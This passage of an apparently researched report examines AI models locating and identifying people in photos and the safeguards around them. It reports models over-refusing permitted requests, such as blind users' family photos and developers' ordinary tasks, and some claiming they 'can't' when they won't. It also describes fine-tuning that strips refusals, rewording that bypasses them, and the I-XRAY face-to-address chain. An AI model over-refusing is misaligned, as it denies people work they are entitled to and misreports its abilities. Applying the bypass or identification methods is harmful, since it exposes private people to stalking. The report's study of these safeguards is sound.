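| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6% |

The best models were about three times as likely as the non-experts to get within 564 metres. GPT-4.1, which does not write out a chain of reasoning before answering, did nearly as well as o3, so reasoning can't explain all of the improvement. OpenAI evidently had not trained its models to refuse a plain request for the address in most of these photos. GPT-5 came out months after OpenAI's statement and still answered 78% of the time. However, these tests used the API, and ChatGPT may have had further safeguards.

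GPT-4o's tiny median error is misleading because the model answered only one photo in eight, presumably the easiest. It left the rest unanswered partly because it was reluctant to answer or failed to follow the format. When Luo and colleagues told it to go through the visual clues first, it gave an address for 74% of the photos it had left unanswered and placed about 12% of them within 564 metres. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4 answered 94% of its unanswered photos but placed only 4% of them that closely.

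Photos of private homes were harder to locate than selfies taken in public. On average across the reasoning models, the share of guesses within 564 metres of the true location was 11 percentage points lower for homes, and another 3 points lower when the photo also showed an identifiable person. This is mildly reassuring, because these photos most need protection.

Claude Mythos Preview's median error of 37 kilometres in Anthropic's test isn't comparable with GPT-5's much smaller one. The California photos covered a small part of the world, and the medians in the table leave out every photo that a model didn't answer.

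Developers can't stop a model from working out where a photo was taken by hiding one part of the picture, as they can hide a face to prevent recognition. Luo and colleagues sorted the clues that three successful models had used into 102 categories. The most common included architecture, vegetation, lighting, number plates, street signs and rubbish bins. When the researchers blurred the relevant clues, the models found others. Random visual noise stopped the models only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture, and noise designed to trigger refusals made them worse at reading text.

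General-purpose safety filters did no better. A classifier trained to detect violence or weapons has no basis for flagging a photo of someone's front garden. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, consistently labelled the photos as safe. *GeoSAFE*, by Sanda, Shinde and colleagues, also finds that general safety frameworks cover location privacy poorly, and that some models wrongly pass more than 40% of unsafe cases.

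### Choosing how much to reveal

Developers can limit how precisely a service reports a location, an option they don't have with names. A service can say that a photo comes from Louisiana without giving the street. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GPTGeoChat, a benchmark that tests whether a separate model can enforce such a limit.

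Researchers bought 1,000 stock photos, mostly of everyday scenes, and had people question GPT-4V about where each was taken. Annotators then marked how precisely each of the 4,072 replies located the photo, from country through city, neighbourhood and the name of the exact place to coordinates. In one conversation, GPT-4V first inferred from English signs and dollar prices that a photo came from the United States. It then recognised the area code on a food truck's menu as that of New Orleans. A moderator set to keep the city private should let the first reply through and withhold the second.

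For every reply, the moderator receives the photo, the conversation so far and the chosen setting, and decides whether the reply reveals something new at the protected level or below. A list of place names isn't enough, because a reply can mention a town without saying the photo was taken there.

Mendes and colleagues tested two kinds of moderator: ordinary models given a prompt describing the task, and versions of LLaVA fine-tuned on example conversations. They scored each moderator from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both missed disclosures and false alarms. Prompted GPT-4V and the fine-tuned models both scored about 0.8 at the country, city and neighbourhood levels. The fine-tuned models were 10% to 15% better at the level of a restaurant's or building's name. Prompted open-weight models, including LLaVA, were often little better than chance.

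The difference was clearer over whole conversations, where one missed reply is enough to reveal the location. Most prompted moderators made mostly one kind of error. LLaVA let too much through, while GPT-4V also withheld broader information that the setting allowed. The fine-tuned models balanced the two errors better. Generating a thousand artificial conversations to train them cost about $261, compared with $6,418 for the thousand conversations that involved people. For the same number of conversations, training on artificial ones worked slightly better, probably because they were longer.

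But each fine-tuned model could enforce only one level, so a service offering all five would need five models. Early attempts to train a single model for every level went badly. For coordinates, a simple text search for numbers in the right format scored 0.78, slightly above GPT-4V's 0.76, so a provider doesn't need a language model for every part of the job.

Details that the moderator lets through may still help someone locate a photo with other tools. Mendes and colleagues set the moderators to reveal only the country, then entered any location details that got through into a mapping service. Even with GPT-4V, the best moderator in this test, the service placed 2% of the photos within 5 kilometres of their true location. That rate would affect many people on a social network with millions of photos.

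A bigger difficulty is deciding who chooses the setting. Mendes and colleagues want it to reflect the wishes of the photo's owner, who might be a travel influencer happy to share every location or someone photographing their own street. A social network can record who posted a picture and store that person's choice, but a chatbot can identify only the person who uploaded it. A stalker who uploaded someone else's photo would choose the most precise setting available.

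### What only the wrapper can control

Photo files often contain metadata, such as the time a picture was taken and the phone's GPS coordinates. If a service passes the coordinates to the model, the model can give the location without analyzing the picture. Training the model can't remove metadata from the file, so the service has to do so before passing the picture on. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Vision*, says that Claude does not parse or receive image metadata. Cloudwards' *Viral ChatGPT Photo Geolocation Game Raises Privacy and Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-4o gave a similar answer about itself in a reviewer's test, but a model's description of its own product is weak evidence.

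Removing metadata is easy and sensible, but it protects people less than one might expect. Anyone who has the original file can read the location coordinates with ordinary photo software. If a product also lets the model run code on uploaded files, it would have to remove the metadata from those copies too, or the model could use code to read the coordinates.

Limits on search tools probably matter more for the conference speaker. Without search, the model can read "Priya" and the name of the event, but it may have no information about who spoke there. Without changing the model, a product maker could turn off search whenever a photo contains a person, or allow text searches but not reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture or similar ones online. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an agent that uses reverse image search, among other tools, to work out where a photo was taken.

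Turning off search for every photo of a person would block harmless requests, such as finding out where to buy the jacket in the picture. A monitor could check each query instead, as one did in Anthropic's test on locating people from their posts. But a search for a conference programme looks harmless without the photo and the user's question, so the monitor would need access to those too. Users can also run the search themselves once the model has listed the clues, though the extra effort will deter all but persistent users.

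The tester who ran the Claude pilot suggested blocking searches for someone's identity unless the picture clearly comes from a public event or shows a public figure. This would protect a stranger on a train but allow a search for the conference speaker. Allowing that search seems reasonable because she chose to appear on stage, but the same photo may also show audience members who made no such choice.

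The service can also hide the model's reasoning from users or run the same output classifier over it as over the answer. The pilot suggests that a provider may miss the name if it checks only the answer. Hiding the reasoning takes away one way for users and researchers to notice what the model is doing. The tester found the problem by reading the reasoning and did not want Anthropic to remove the display. Hiding it also would not stop the model from continuing to search for the name and perhaps giving it in a later answer.

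### What needs judgement

No setting in the product around the model can determine whether a particular answer is appropriate. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* argues that blanket bans on locating photos fail because they treat legitimate and malicious uses alike. Contextual integrity is the idea that privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that suits the context. By that standard, a model can give the exact location of a famous bridge but usually shouldn't do so for a photo taken in someone's kitchen.

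*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small open-weight models judge how much of a photo's location to reveal. Human annotators had decided for each photo whether a model should withhold the location, name at most the country or city, or give the exact place. The models' answers matched the annotators' choice 28% to 47% of the time, while random guessing would score about 33%.

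Before a model began its answer, its internal state already contained better information than the answer reflected. A simple probe of that state predicted the right level 54% to 59% of the time. The models apparently represented the difference between private and public scenes to some extent but did not use it when they answered.

Chen and colleagues therefore used the internal state to control the answer. Their system first predicts the right level from it. If the answer should be more or less precise than the middle level, the system changes the internal state h while the model writes:

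h_new = h + α · v

Here v is a direction calculated from earlier answers that revealed more or less than the middle level, and α sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same. The table compares this with two other methods for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

| Method | Right level | Revealed too much | Revealed too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| Privacy policy in the system prompt | 35.4% | 23.9% | 40.7% |
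| Fine-tuning | 60.5% | 12.3% | 27.2% |
| Changing the internal state | 54.3% | 28.0% | 17.7% |

The written policy made the model more cautious but no better at telling which photos needed caution. Luo and colleagues also found that prompts led models to refuse harmless requests and still answer risky ones. Fine-tuning worked best on the photos, though the model was still wrong about two in five. Changing the model's internal state was less accurate but easier to adjust, at least for a provider with access to the model's internals.

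In this test, the right level depended on the picture, not on how the user phrased the request. That makes it harder to talk the model into revealing more. In the Cloudwards test, by contrast, GPT-4o declined to locate a picture that it took for a Google Street View image, but tried after the reviewer said he had taken the photo himself, a claim it could not check.

But ignoring the user's reason also has a drawback. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues) lists disaster response among the benefits of locating photos. A rescue team with a picture of a flooded house needs the exact address, but a model that considers only the picture would withhold it because the picture shows a private home.

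## What remains if the weights leak, are released or are fine-tuned?

Anyone who runs a copy of the weights on their own computers chooses what to put around the model. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API has less freedom, because the altered weights stay on the provider's servers.

| Safeguard | Someone holds the weights | A customer fine-tunes through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | Gone | Still apply |
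| Blurring and classifiers | Gone | Still apply, if the provider uses them on API traffic |
| System prompt | Gone | The customer writes it |
| Refusal training | Lasts until someone trains it away | The customer's training may weaken it |
| Inability | Lasts until someone teaches the capability again | Lasts unless the customer's data teaches the capability |

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the outer safeguards, including OpenAI's voice check and Anthropic's probe, and so doesn't have to defeat them.

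A developer who plans to release weights knows the wrapper won't apply and can test the model without it. A company whose weights are stolen may have tested mainly the complete service, so its safety results would be weak evidence of how the stolen copy behaves. The company may also have stored a version from before refusal training, and a thief who takes that version has no refusals to remove.

### How little training weakens a refusal

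*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight language models, with 40 settings for each pairing. An automated evaluator scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. The study excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%, since a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. On every model, the most harmful remaining attack scored above 0.74. Most of these attacks were forms of fine-tuning, but someone with the weights can also remove refusals by editing a model's internals directly.

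Those were text models. The closest evidence for models that process images comes from Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 1,500 examples that paired photos of faces with racist answers, such as the claim that a teenage boy was already in a gang. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse this kind of ungrounded inference. One pass through the examples took 375 weight updates, which probably costs a few dollars in rented computing time.

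They then asked the model 250 ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. A second model rated the harmfulness of the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100. The average rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 afterwards. It was only 41.2 after fine-tuning on questions without pictures, so a developer who checked a fine-tuned model with text alone could underestimate the damage.

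With a lighter form of fine-tuning, the score on pictures was 39.1. Gulati and Raval report the same score and margin of error for a run in which only 10% of the data was harmful, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. These scores also aren't refusal rates, because a model can score high by producing an insult when nobody asked for anything forbidden.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the text model Llama-3.1 8B to stop declining harmless requests, as a frustrated developer might. The share of harmless requests it refused fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 11.3% to 87.3%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a smaller but substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning on school maths problems.

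None of these experiments measured refusals to name a face. There is little reason to expect those refusals to be more robust, because rewording the instruction was enough to bypass them in GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Customers who fine-tune through an API

A customer who fine-tunes through an API uploads examples, and the provider does the training. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans uploaded images and leaves out any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. A customer therefore can't upload photos of people with their names as the desired answers, which would teach the model who they are and would be the most direct way to train away a refusal to identify them.

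The filter seems imprecise. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that it had skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, although nearly all the pictures were of plants. The listed reasons included broken links and invalid formats as well as faces, so the face check may not have caused all the skips.

Scanning images does less to protect refusals in general, because training on harmless examples can weaken them too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with some experiments, concludes that checking the content of training data is unlikely to catch an attack that uses only harmless examples. In those experiments, models that refused more at the start also kept more of their refusals, so the original training still gives some protection.

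Providers therefore have to examine the finished model as well. OpenAI said in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* that it continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors how customers use them. Microsoft checks both the training data and the outputs of fine-tuned models on Azure, with thresholds that customers cannot change. It is unclear whether either company's tests include requests to identify people.

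Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about whether customers can fine-tune models on images. One page restricts fine-tuning to text and code models, while the troubleshooting guide explains what to do when vision fine-tuning skips a picture because it contains a person or a face. One of the two is probably out of date.

Restrictions in the product protect more when a model is fine-tuned through the provider's API than they do after a leak. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusal to name people, a provider that blurs faces in API images still keeps those faces from reaching the model, and it can still close the account. A developer who relied only on trained refusals would have lost most of the protection.

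OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Its *Deprecations* shows that the company closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and to inactive customers on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027, but models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, in which the developer repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective. The researchers tested the method on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with up to 26 different attacks per subject, most of them 500 training steps long. They presented the results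 as a sign that the problem was tractable, but acknowledged that resistance varied with the type of attack.

Later results were much less favourable. The 21 models that Hossain and colleagues broke included one trained with TAR and four with other added defences. They also cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, whereas outside testers found that the best methods resist several hundred. A developer who simulates attacks can prepare only for the ones they think of, and a real attacker can try others.

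Unlearning has a similar weakness. When Lin and colleagues retrained their celebrity models on photos of the forgotten people, 1% of the original forgetting data was enough to reverse more than 80% of the forgetting for one method. That would be about a dozen pictures, given three celebrities with 500 photos each and a fifth of the photos held back for testing. A dozen labelled photos might also teach three new faces to a model that had never seen them, so this result alone doesn't prove that the names had stayed in the weights, though the difference would matter little to an attacker.

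O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success by keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several text-only models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them removed documents on dual-use biology (research that could also help someone make a weapon) from the training data. The strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the main training data. In a gentler version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

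The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning them for roughly 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models largely resisted this training, and the researchers describe their resistance as more than ten times that of defences added after the main training run. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those added defences but gave the filtered models no new knowledge of biological threats.

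The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that is roughly $100, so a determined attacker could easily afford to go on for longer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the real obstacle is finding suitable text to train on. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### Would ignorance protect faces?

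TAR and *Deep Ignorance* studied hazardous technical knowledge in text-only models, but part of the result should carry over to faces. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. The link between a particular face and a particular name is a precise fact, so a model that never learned it should still be unable to name the face after someone removes its refusals.

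Restoring a privacy-sensitive capability can take an attacker less effort than restoring dangerous biological knowledge. To make a model useful for virology again, an attacker needs thousands of expert documents and has to recover much of the field. A stalker who wants the model to recognise an ex-partner already has the photos on their phone, and may need it to learn only one name.

An attacker may not have to train anything, either. *Personalization Toolkit* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2025) enabled unmodified vision-language models to recognise particular people and objects from a few reference pictures, five each in the paper's own benchmark. Separate vision software compares new pictures with the reference pictures, much as with a face gallery. It then draws a coloured box around the match and gives the chat model the name, which the model uses in its answers.

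Seifi and colleagues intended harmless uses, such as an assistant that can tell which cup is yours. *Personalized Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which also aims at convenience, argues that a single photo of someone's face is enough for a model to recognize them. Both methods are meant for a small group of people, and finding one stranger among millions is a much harder matching problem. But they show that a model that can't name someone may be able to once a user supplies a tiny gallery of faces.

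*Deep Ignorance* found the same weakness in text. The filtered models scored well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, prevented this unless the attacker had also fine-tuned the model. This partial defence would be awkward for faces, because the model would have to become bad at using a person's name it had just been given.

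Filtering would also be harder than it is for dual-use biology. Developers can find many of those documents by their technical terms, but names appear in a huge share of ordinary captions and news stories. When developers blurred faces in training images or removed names from captions, their models could still name some celebrities.

### Are leaked weights the main danger?

Someone who stole the weights would escape almost every safeguard, but would gain less ability to name strangers than that suggests.

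Anyone can already download a model that names famous people. In *Qwen3-VL*, Alibaba Cloud announced an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters and advertised its ability to recognise celebrities. A model of that size needs expensive hardware, but much smaller ones have some of the same ability. The Qwen model that Lin and colleagues used has only about 3 billion parameters, and it correctly named ten celebrities in more than 400 photos each. Lin and colleagues chose those ten because the model knew them, so this doesn't show how many others it could name.

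For private people, though, the models in PII-VisBench could only make up names. A stolen commercial model might recognize more local politicians and minor athletes, but it could not on its own identify someone whose captioned photos were never in its training data. A user would need a gallery to identify that person, and companies already sell access to very large ones.

The camera glasses that two Harvard students demonstrated in 2024 are a good test of the claim. Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024), in *I-XRAY*, their own account of the project, describe a chain of five technologies:

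| Component | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Camera in Meta's glasses | A photo of a stranger's face |
| Face search engine | Web pages with matching photos |
| Large language model | A name, occupation and other details from the text of those pages |
| People-search website | Home address, phone number and relatives |
| Service that looks up phone numbers | Part of the person's social security number |

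The language model only read what the face search returned, so the system would still have worked despite refusal training on photos, blurring or unlearning.

404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes the students' system as something that big technology companies had refused to release. The two students, Nguyen and Ardayfio, could still build it because the parts were sold separately. They note that a phone or any hidden camera would have worked in place of the glasses. They give no success rate, so their account shows that the system can work but not how often it names the right person.

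The students' account also contains the best argument on the other side. Face search and people-search sites had existed since 2017, but the students say I-XRAY was unique because language models let it run entirely automatically. Before that, someone had to open the search results, work out which name belonged to the face and type it into the next site. If that takes ten minutes per person, identifying 60 people in a train carriage takes ten hours, while a program can do it before the journey ends.

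An open or stolen model makes this kind of automation harder to stop. A company that hosts a model can notice an account that processes hundreds of strangers' profiles, and it can train the model to refuse to compile them. GPT-5 often refused to link scattered personal details in Sun and colleagues' tests, while the open-weight Qwen3-VL hardly ever refused. Someone who runs a model at home also leaves no record with a provider. A capable model can also write software, so it could help its user build a private gallery, for example from a university's staff pages, instead of using PimEyes.

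The students' argument about automation is convincing, but that automation depends on reading web pages and writing code. Developers can't remove those abilities without ruining the model, and good open-weight models have had them for some time. A further leak would add only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best one that people can download legally. Restricting face recognition would barely reduce that difference, whether the restriction was in the weights or in the product around the model.

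For private people, then, the gallery is the more important target, and it is one of the few parts of the chain that they can do something about. Nguyen and Ardayfio point out that PimEyes and a competitor let people remove themselves for free, whereas nobody can remove their face from a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. But people have to know that a service exists before they can remove themselves from it, and doing so doesn't affect a gallery that someone keeps at home.

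Leaked weights matter more for working out where a photo was taken, because the model can do this itself, without a gallery. Even so, judging by Anthropic's photo test, someone who stole Claude Mythos Preview would place only about seven more photos in every hundred within one kilometre of where they were taken than someone who downloaded Kimi K3.

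## What do overly broad restrictions cost, and whom?

Restrictions on how AI handles faces also affect people who aren't trying to identify strangers. In the best-documented case, users of an app for blind people lost descriptions of their own families in 2023 because the model behind the app could identify some people by their faces.

### Be My Eyes in 2023

Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers who describe what is in front of the user's phone. In March 2023, nearly 200 people began testing its Be My AI tool, which used GPT-4V to write the descriptions. By September, according to OpenAI, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including themselves, people they met and people in social-media posts. One was grateful for descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died.

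By July the app had stopped describing faces to Jonathan Mosen, and in September it became stricter. David Redmond, who wrote about the app for the website vi.ie, recalls that it went from blurring faces to rejecting any image that contained one.

Comments on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, describe the effects. A newly married man could not get descriptions of his wedding photos and felt shut out of the conversation about them. Another user and their boyfriend, both blind, had been sending each other selfies for the app to describe. The app blocked those, along with a photo of a funnel cake the user took for him, apparently because the user was holding it. The error message mentioned sensitive content, not faces, so when it appeared on a picture from Prince Harry's Facebook page, the user first thought the prince had posted nudes. None of these commenters was asking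 the app to name a stranger. They were unusually motivated to complain, though, and their stories don't show how many testers had the same trouble.

On 18 September, Be My Eyes published a statement that largely sided with its users. It distinguished identifying someone, which it said raised complicated legal issues, from giving the basic description a sighted person gets by looking. Without descriptions, it said, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. According to Redmond, the company updated its privacy policy the next morning, and the app was soon describing faces again. Its chief executive confirmed to him that the feature was working but did not explain why.

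A week later OpenAI wrote that it was designing safeguards to let the app describe people's features without naming them. It also hoped to someday find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do.

OpenAI had reason to worry, since Redmond says the app once gave him someone's name when he had not asked for it. A rule that allows descriptions but forbids names therefore has to work for requests like "Describe this picture" as well as "Who is this?"

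### What blind users get now

Be My AI now describes pictures with faces in them but doesn't identify people or give detailed information about them, according to Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI* as of August 2026. The company still blurs faces for users in Illinois.

The reason is a 2008 state law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. According to the ACLU of Illinois, which led the campaign for the law, private companies must inform people in writing before they collect biometric data such as fingerprints. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions are legal, but it points out that lawsuits under the act have cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

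A federal appeals court has since given the company's reading some support. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) discusses *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms*, in which the court dismissed a man's claim because the face scan Meta made could not be used to identify him. A service that only describes faces may be in a similar position. But a court might not treat a chat model the same way as Meta's software, and a small company can't easily afford to find out. So a blind person in Chicago gets a worse service than one across the state line in Indiana, although nobody has shown that the better service is illegal.

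The app has grown since the pilot to more than a million blind and low-vision users, with about 16,000 joining each month, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*.

Refusing to describe a picture can also reduce blind users' own privacy. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) lists what they may want to keep private, including pregnancy tests, untidy rooms and unflattering photos of themselves. If the app refuses, the user has to show the picture to a relative or a volunteer instead.

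More description isn't always better, however. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, warns that people who cannot check a model's assessment of their appearance may be especially vulnerable to it. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of visually impaired people, found that such models often failed to identify and act on users' intentions. This is a problem for any policy that requires the model to judge the user's purpose before it answers.

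### Developers, archives and researchers

Developers ran into the same restrictions with photos that had nothing to do with privacy. In *GPT-4 with Vision prompts involving people*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer wanted the model to choose the best pictures from a set, favouring those in which everyone was looking at the camera. When the developer asked for photos of "the person with grey hair and glasses", without asking for a name, the model replied that it could not help with requests involving real people.

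The mere presence of people seems to have triggered other refusals. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests, includes a request for a story about a doctor and a nurse, based on two people in a photo. Llama 3.2 replied that it could not create sexually explicit content. The burden can also depend on ethnicity. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, requests to alter a face drew more refusals when they mentioned Asian or Hispanic identities than when they mentioned Black or White ones.

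A description without a name is often useless to archives and newsrooms. A catalogue entry that reads "man in a dark suit at a lectern" won't help anyone find a minister's speech. The GDELT Project's *Multimodal Generative AI Experiments* tested several models on television news images. GPT-4 described the screen but declined to identify the person, citing its content policy, and one of Google's services returned no output. In *Speaking images* (2025), a project on the automated description of artworks, researchers gave Llama a black-and-white portrait of the Italian artist Alberto Burri in sunglasses. In one run, the model labelled the portrait harmful and linked it to child grooming.

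The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, reports that some companies reject all images of people or protests, or even all news images. It argues that companies should restrict what models generate much more than what they detect, because a model that can't recognise hateful images can't help filter them. This argument is persuasive for hate speech but much less so for faces, because recognising the person is itself the harm.

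Refusals also make it harder to test models for bias. Many tests ask directly about the people in a photo, and models with guardrails refuse so often that their bias is hard to measure. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids refusals by presenting the photo as information about the user and asking for something unrelated, such as a story or the answer to an exam question. In a sample of these prompts, no model refused.

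### When "can't" means "won't"

A refusal does extra damage when it misleads the user about what the model can do. *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding for Southeast Asia, reports that GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the speaker-recognition questions and answered the rest correctly. Anyone who saw only GPT-4o's low score would conclude that it was bad at recognising speakers.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *MMPB*, tested whether models can learn about someone in a user's life. They introduced a person to each model under a made-up label, using either two photos or a short description. They then asked, for example, whether that person appeared in a new picture, or which activity in the picture the person would enjoy. When they used photos, the most evasive model evaded 2,237 of 7,501 questions about people. One response from InternVL2.5-78B was, "I can't identify or recognize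 people in images."

Averaged over both kinds of introduction, the commercial models recognised objects slightly better than the open ones (79% against 76%) but people less well (69% against 74%). Some of this is intended, since OpenAI's rules for GPT-4V covered checking whether two photos show the same person. But when the user has already listed someone's likes and dislikes, answering a question about which activity that person would enjoy reveals nothing about a stranger.

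### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal is hard to measure mainly because it is hard to choose the harmless requests and decide what counts as a refusal. The requests have to look risky, or nearly every model will pass. *MOSSBench* (2024), an early over-refusal benchmark for images, counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, so a model could get a perfect score while describing every photo wrongly.

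One way of combining over-refusal with refusals of harmful requests comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how cautious they are. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones refused. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Then:

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

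High separation means that the model can tell the two kinds of request apart, and a low threshold means that it refuses readily. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports both measures with and without a blank image. Adding the image barely changed Gemma-3-12B's separation, from 2.43 to 2.45, but lowered its threshold from 0.48 to −0.21. Nearly all of the model's extra refusals therefore came from the lower threshold.

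Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, tested 16 models on requests whose meaning depends on the picture and the text together. The harmless set has 296 requests, such as questions about violence in a video game. A selection of the results:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Risky requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% | 66.6% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 90.0% | 36.2% |
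| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 86.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 74.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.1% | 70.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was the safest model but also refused the most harmless requests. It answered only 29.5% of the requests in a subset that included questions about public information. Liu and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, which is clear among the open models. But Gemini 3 Pro was less than four percentage points behind Qwen on safety and thirty ahead on harmless requests, so a developer can get similar safety without Qwen's rate of over-refusal.

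Counting refusals has another weakness, because the best answer may be a partial one. For a stranger's photo, it could describe the coat and the expression but leave out the name. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) call this safe completion in *DUAL-Bench*. They asked 18 models to describe images that contained dangerous written instructions, and gave credit for describing the picture, warning about the text and not repeating the dangerous details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this 12.9% of the time. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the requests, and GPT-5 answered 97% directly.

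The human comparison in *DUAL-Bench* scored 100% for safe completion and also 100% for refusal, presumably because the judging method counts withholding the dangerous part as an indirect refusal. A ranking based only on refusals would have placed people last.

*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that models over-refuse partly because their training encourages them to imagine bad motives. Deng, Xing and colleagues studied requests in which the image and the text each look harmless but may be risky together. They gave a small Qwen model existing notes on what each user supposedly intended, many of which assumed malice that neither the image nor the text supported. With these notes, the model refused in its first sentence 45.0% of the time, up from 12.9% without them, and the share of answers that were both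 safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%.

They then wrote new notes that recorded only the visible evidence and what remained uncertain. With these notes, refusals fell to 12.1% and good answers rose to 41.7%. To keep the improvement without the notes, they trained a copy of the model that saw only the picture and the request. As the copy wrote each answer, the original model, which could see the notes, gave its own probabilities for each next word, and training moved the copy's probabilities closer to those.

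This took 1,447 safety examples. On one pair of benchmarks, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5%, and on *MOSSBench* it rose from 29.3% to 37.0%. A third benchmark showed no change. The scores are still low, and another AI model judged the answers, but the finding about motives is useful for face policies. A model trained to treat everyone who asks "Who is this?" as a stalker will probably refuse many people who are sorting family albums.

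### What the error rates mean in practice

The number of people a restriction inconveniences depends on how common forbidden requests are. OpenAI reported that, when asked to identify voices, GPT-4o correctly refused 98% of forbidden requests and correctly answered 83% of permitted ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 such requests, of which 500 are forbidden and 9,500 are permitted. GPT-4o would answer 10 of the forbidden requests (2%) and refuse 1,615 of the permitted ones (17%). More than three-quarters of its refusals would go to people making permitted requests.

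The table varies the number of forbidden questions. Its last column assumes that an unrestricted model would have answered all of them.

| Forbidden questions in 10,000 | Forbidden questions answered | Legitimate questions refused | Legitimate questions refused for each forbidden answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 850 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 10 | 1,615 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,692 | 35 |

Even the result in the last row may be acceptable, because someone who wants the source of a famous quotation can look it up, while someone whom a stalker has identified may have to move house. The 17% may also overstate the rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI's permitted questions included awkward cases such as a stranger reciting Lincoln. But refusing questions about photos is worse for blind people, who can't look at the photo themselves as a sighted person can.

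### Making exceptions

Exempting blind users or news archives from a restriction is easiest in the product around the model. Microsoft can switch off Azure's blurring for one approved customer, and Be My Eyes can keep blurring for one state, without changing the model or anyone else's service. It is harder to know who qualifies. During the 2023 block, some AppleVis commenters suspected that it depended on location. One turned off location detection and got two pictures described, though others stayed blocked. Another tried a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from, without success. Location may have had nothing to do with the block, but people will clearly try to get around the limits of any exception.

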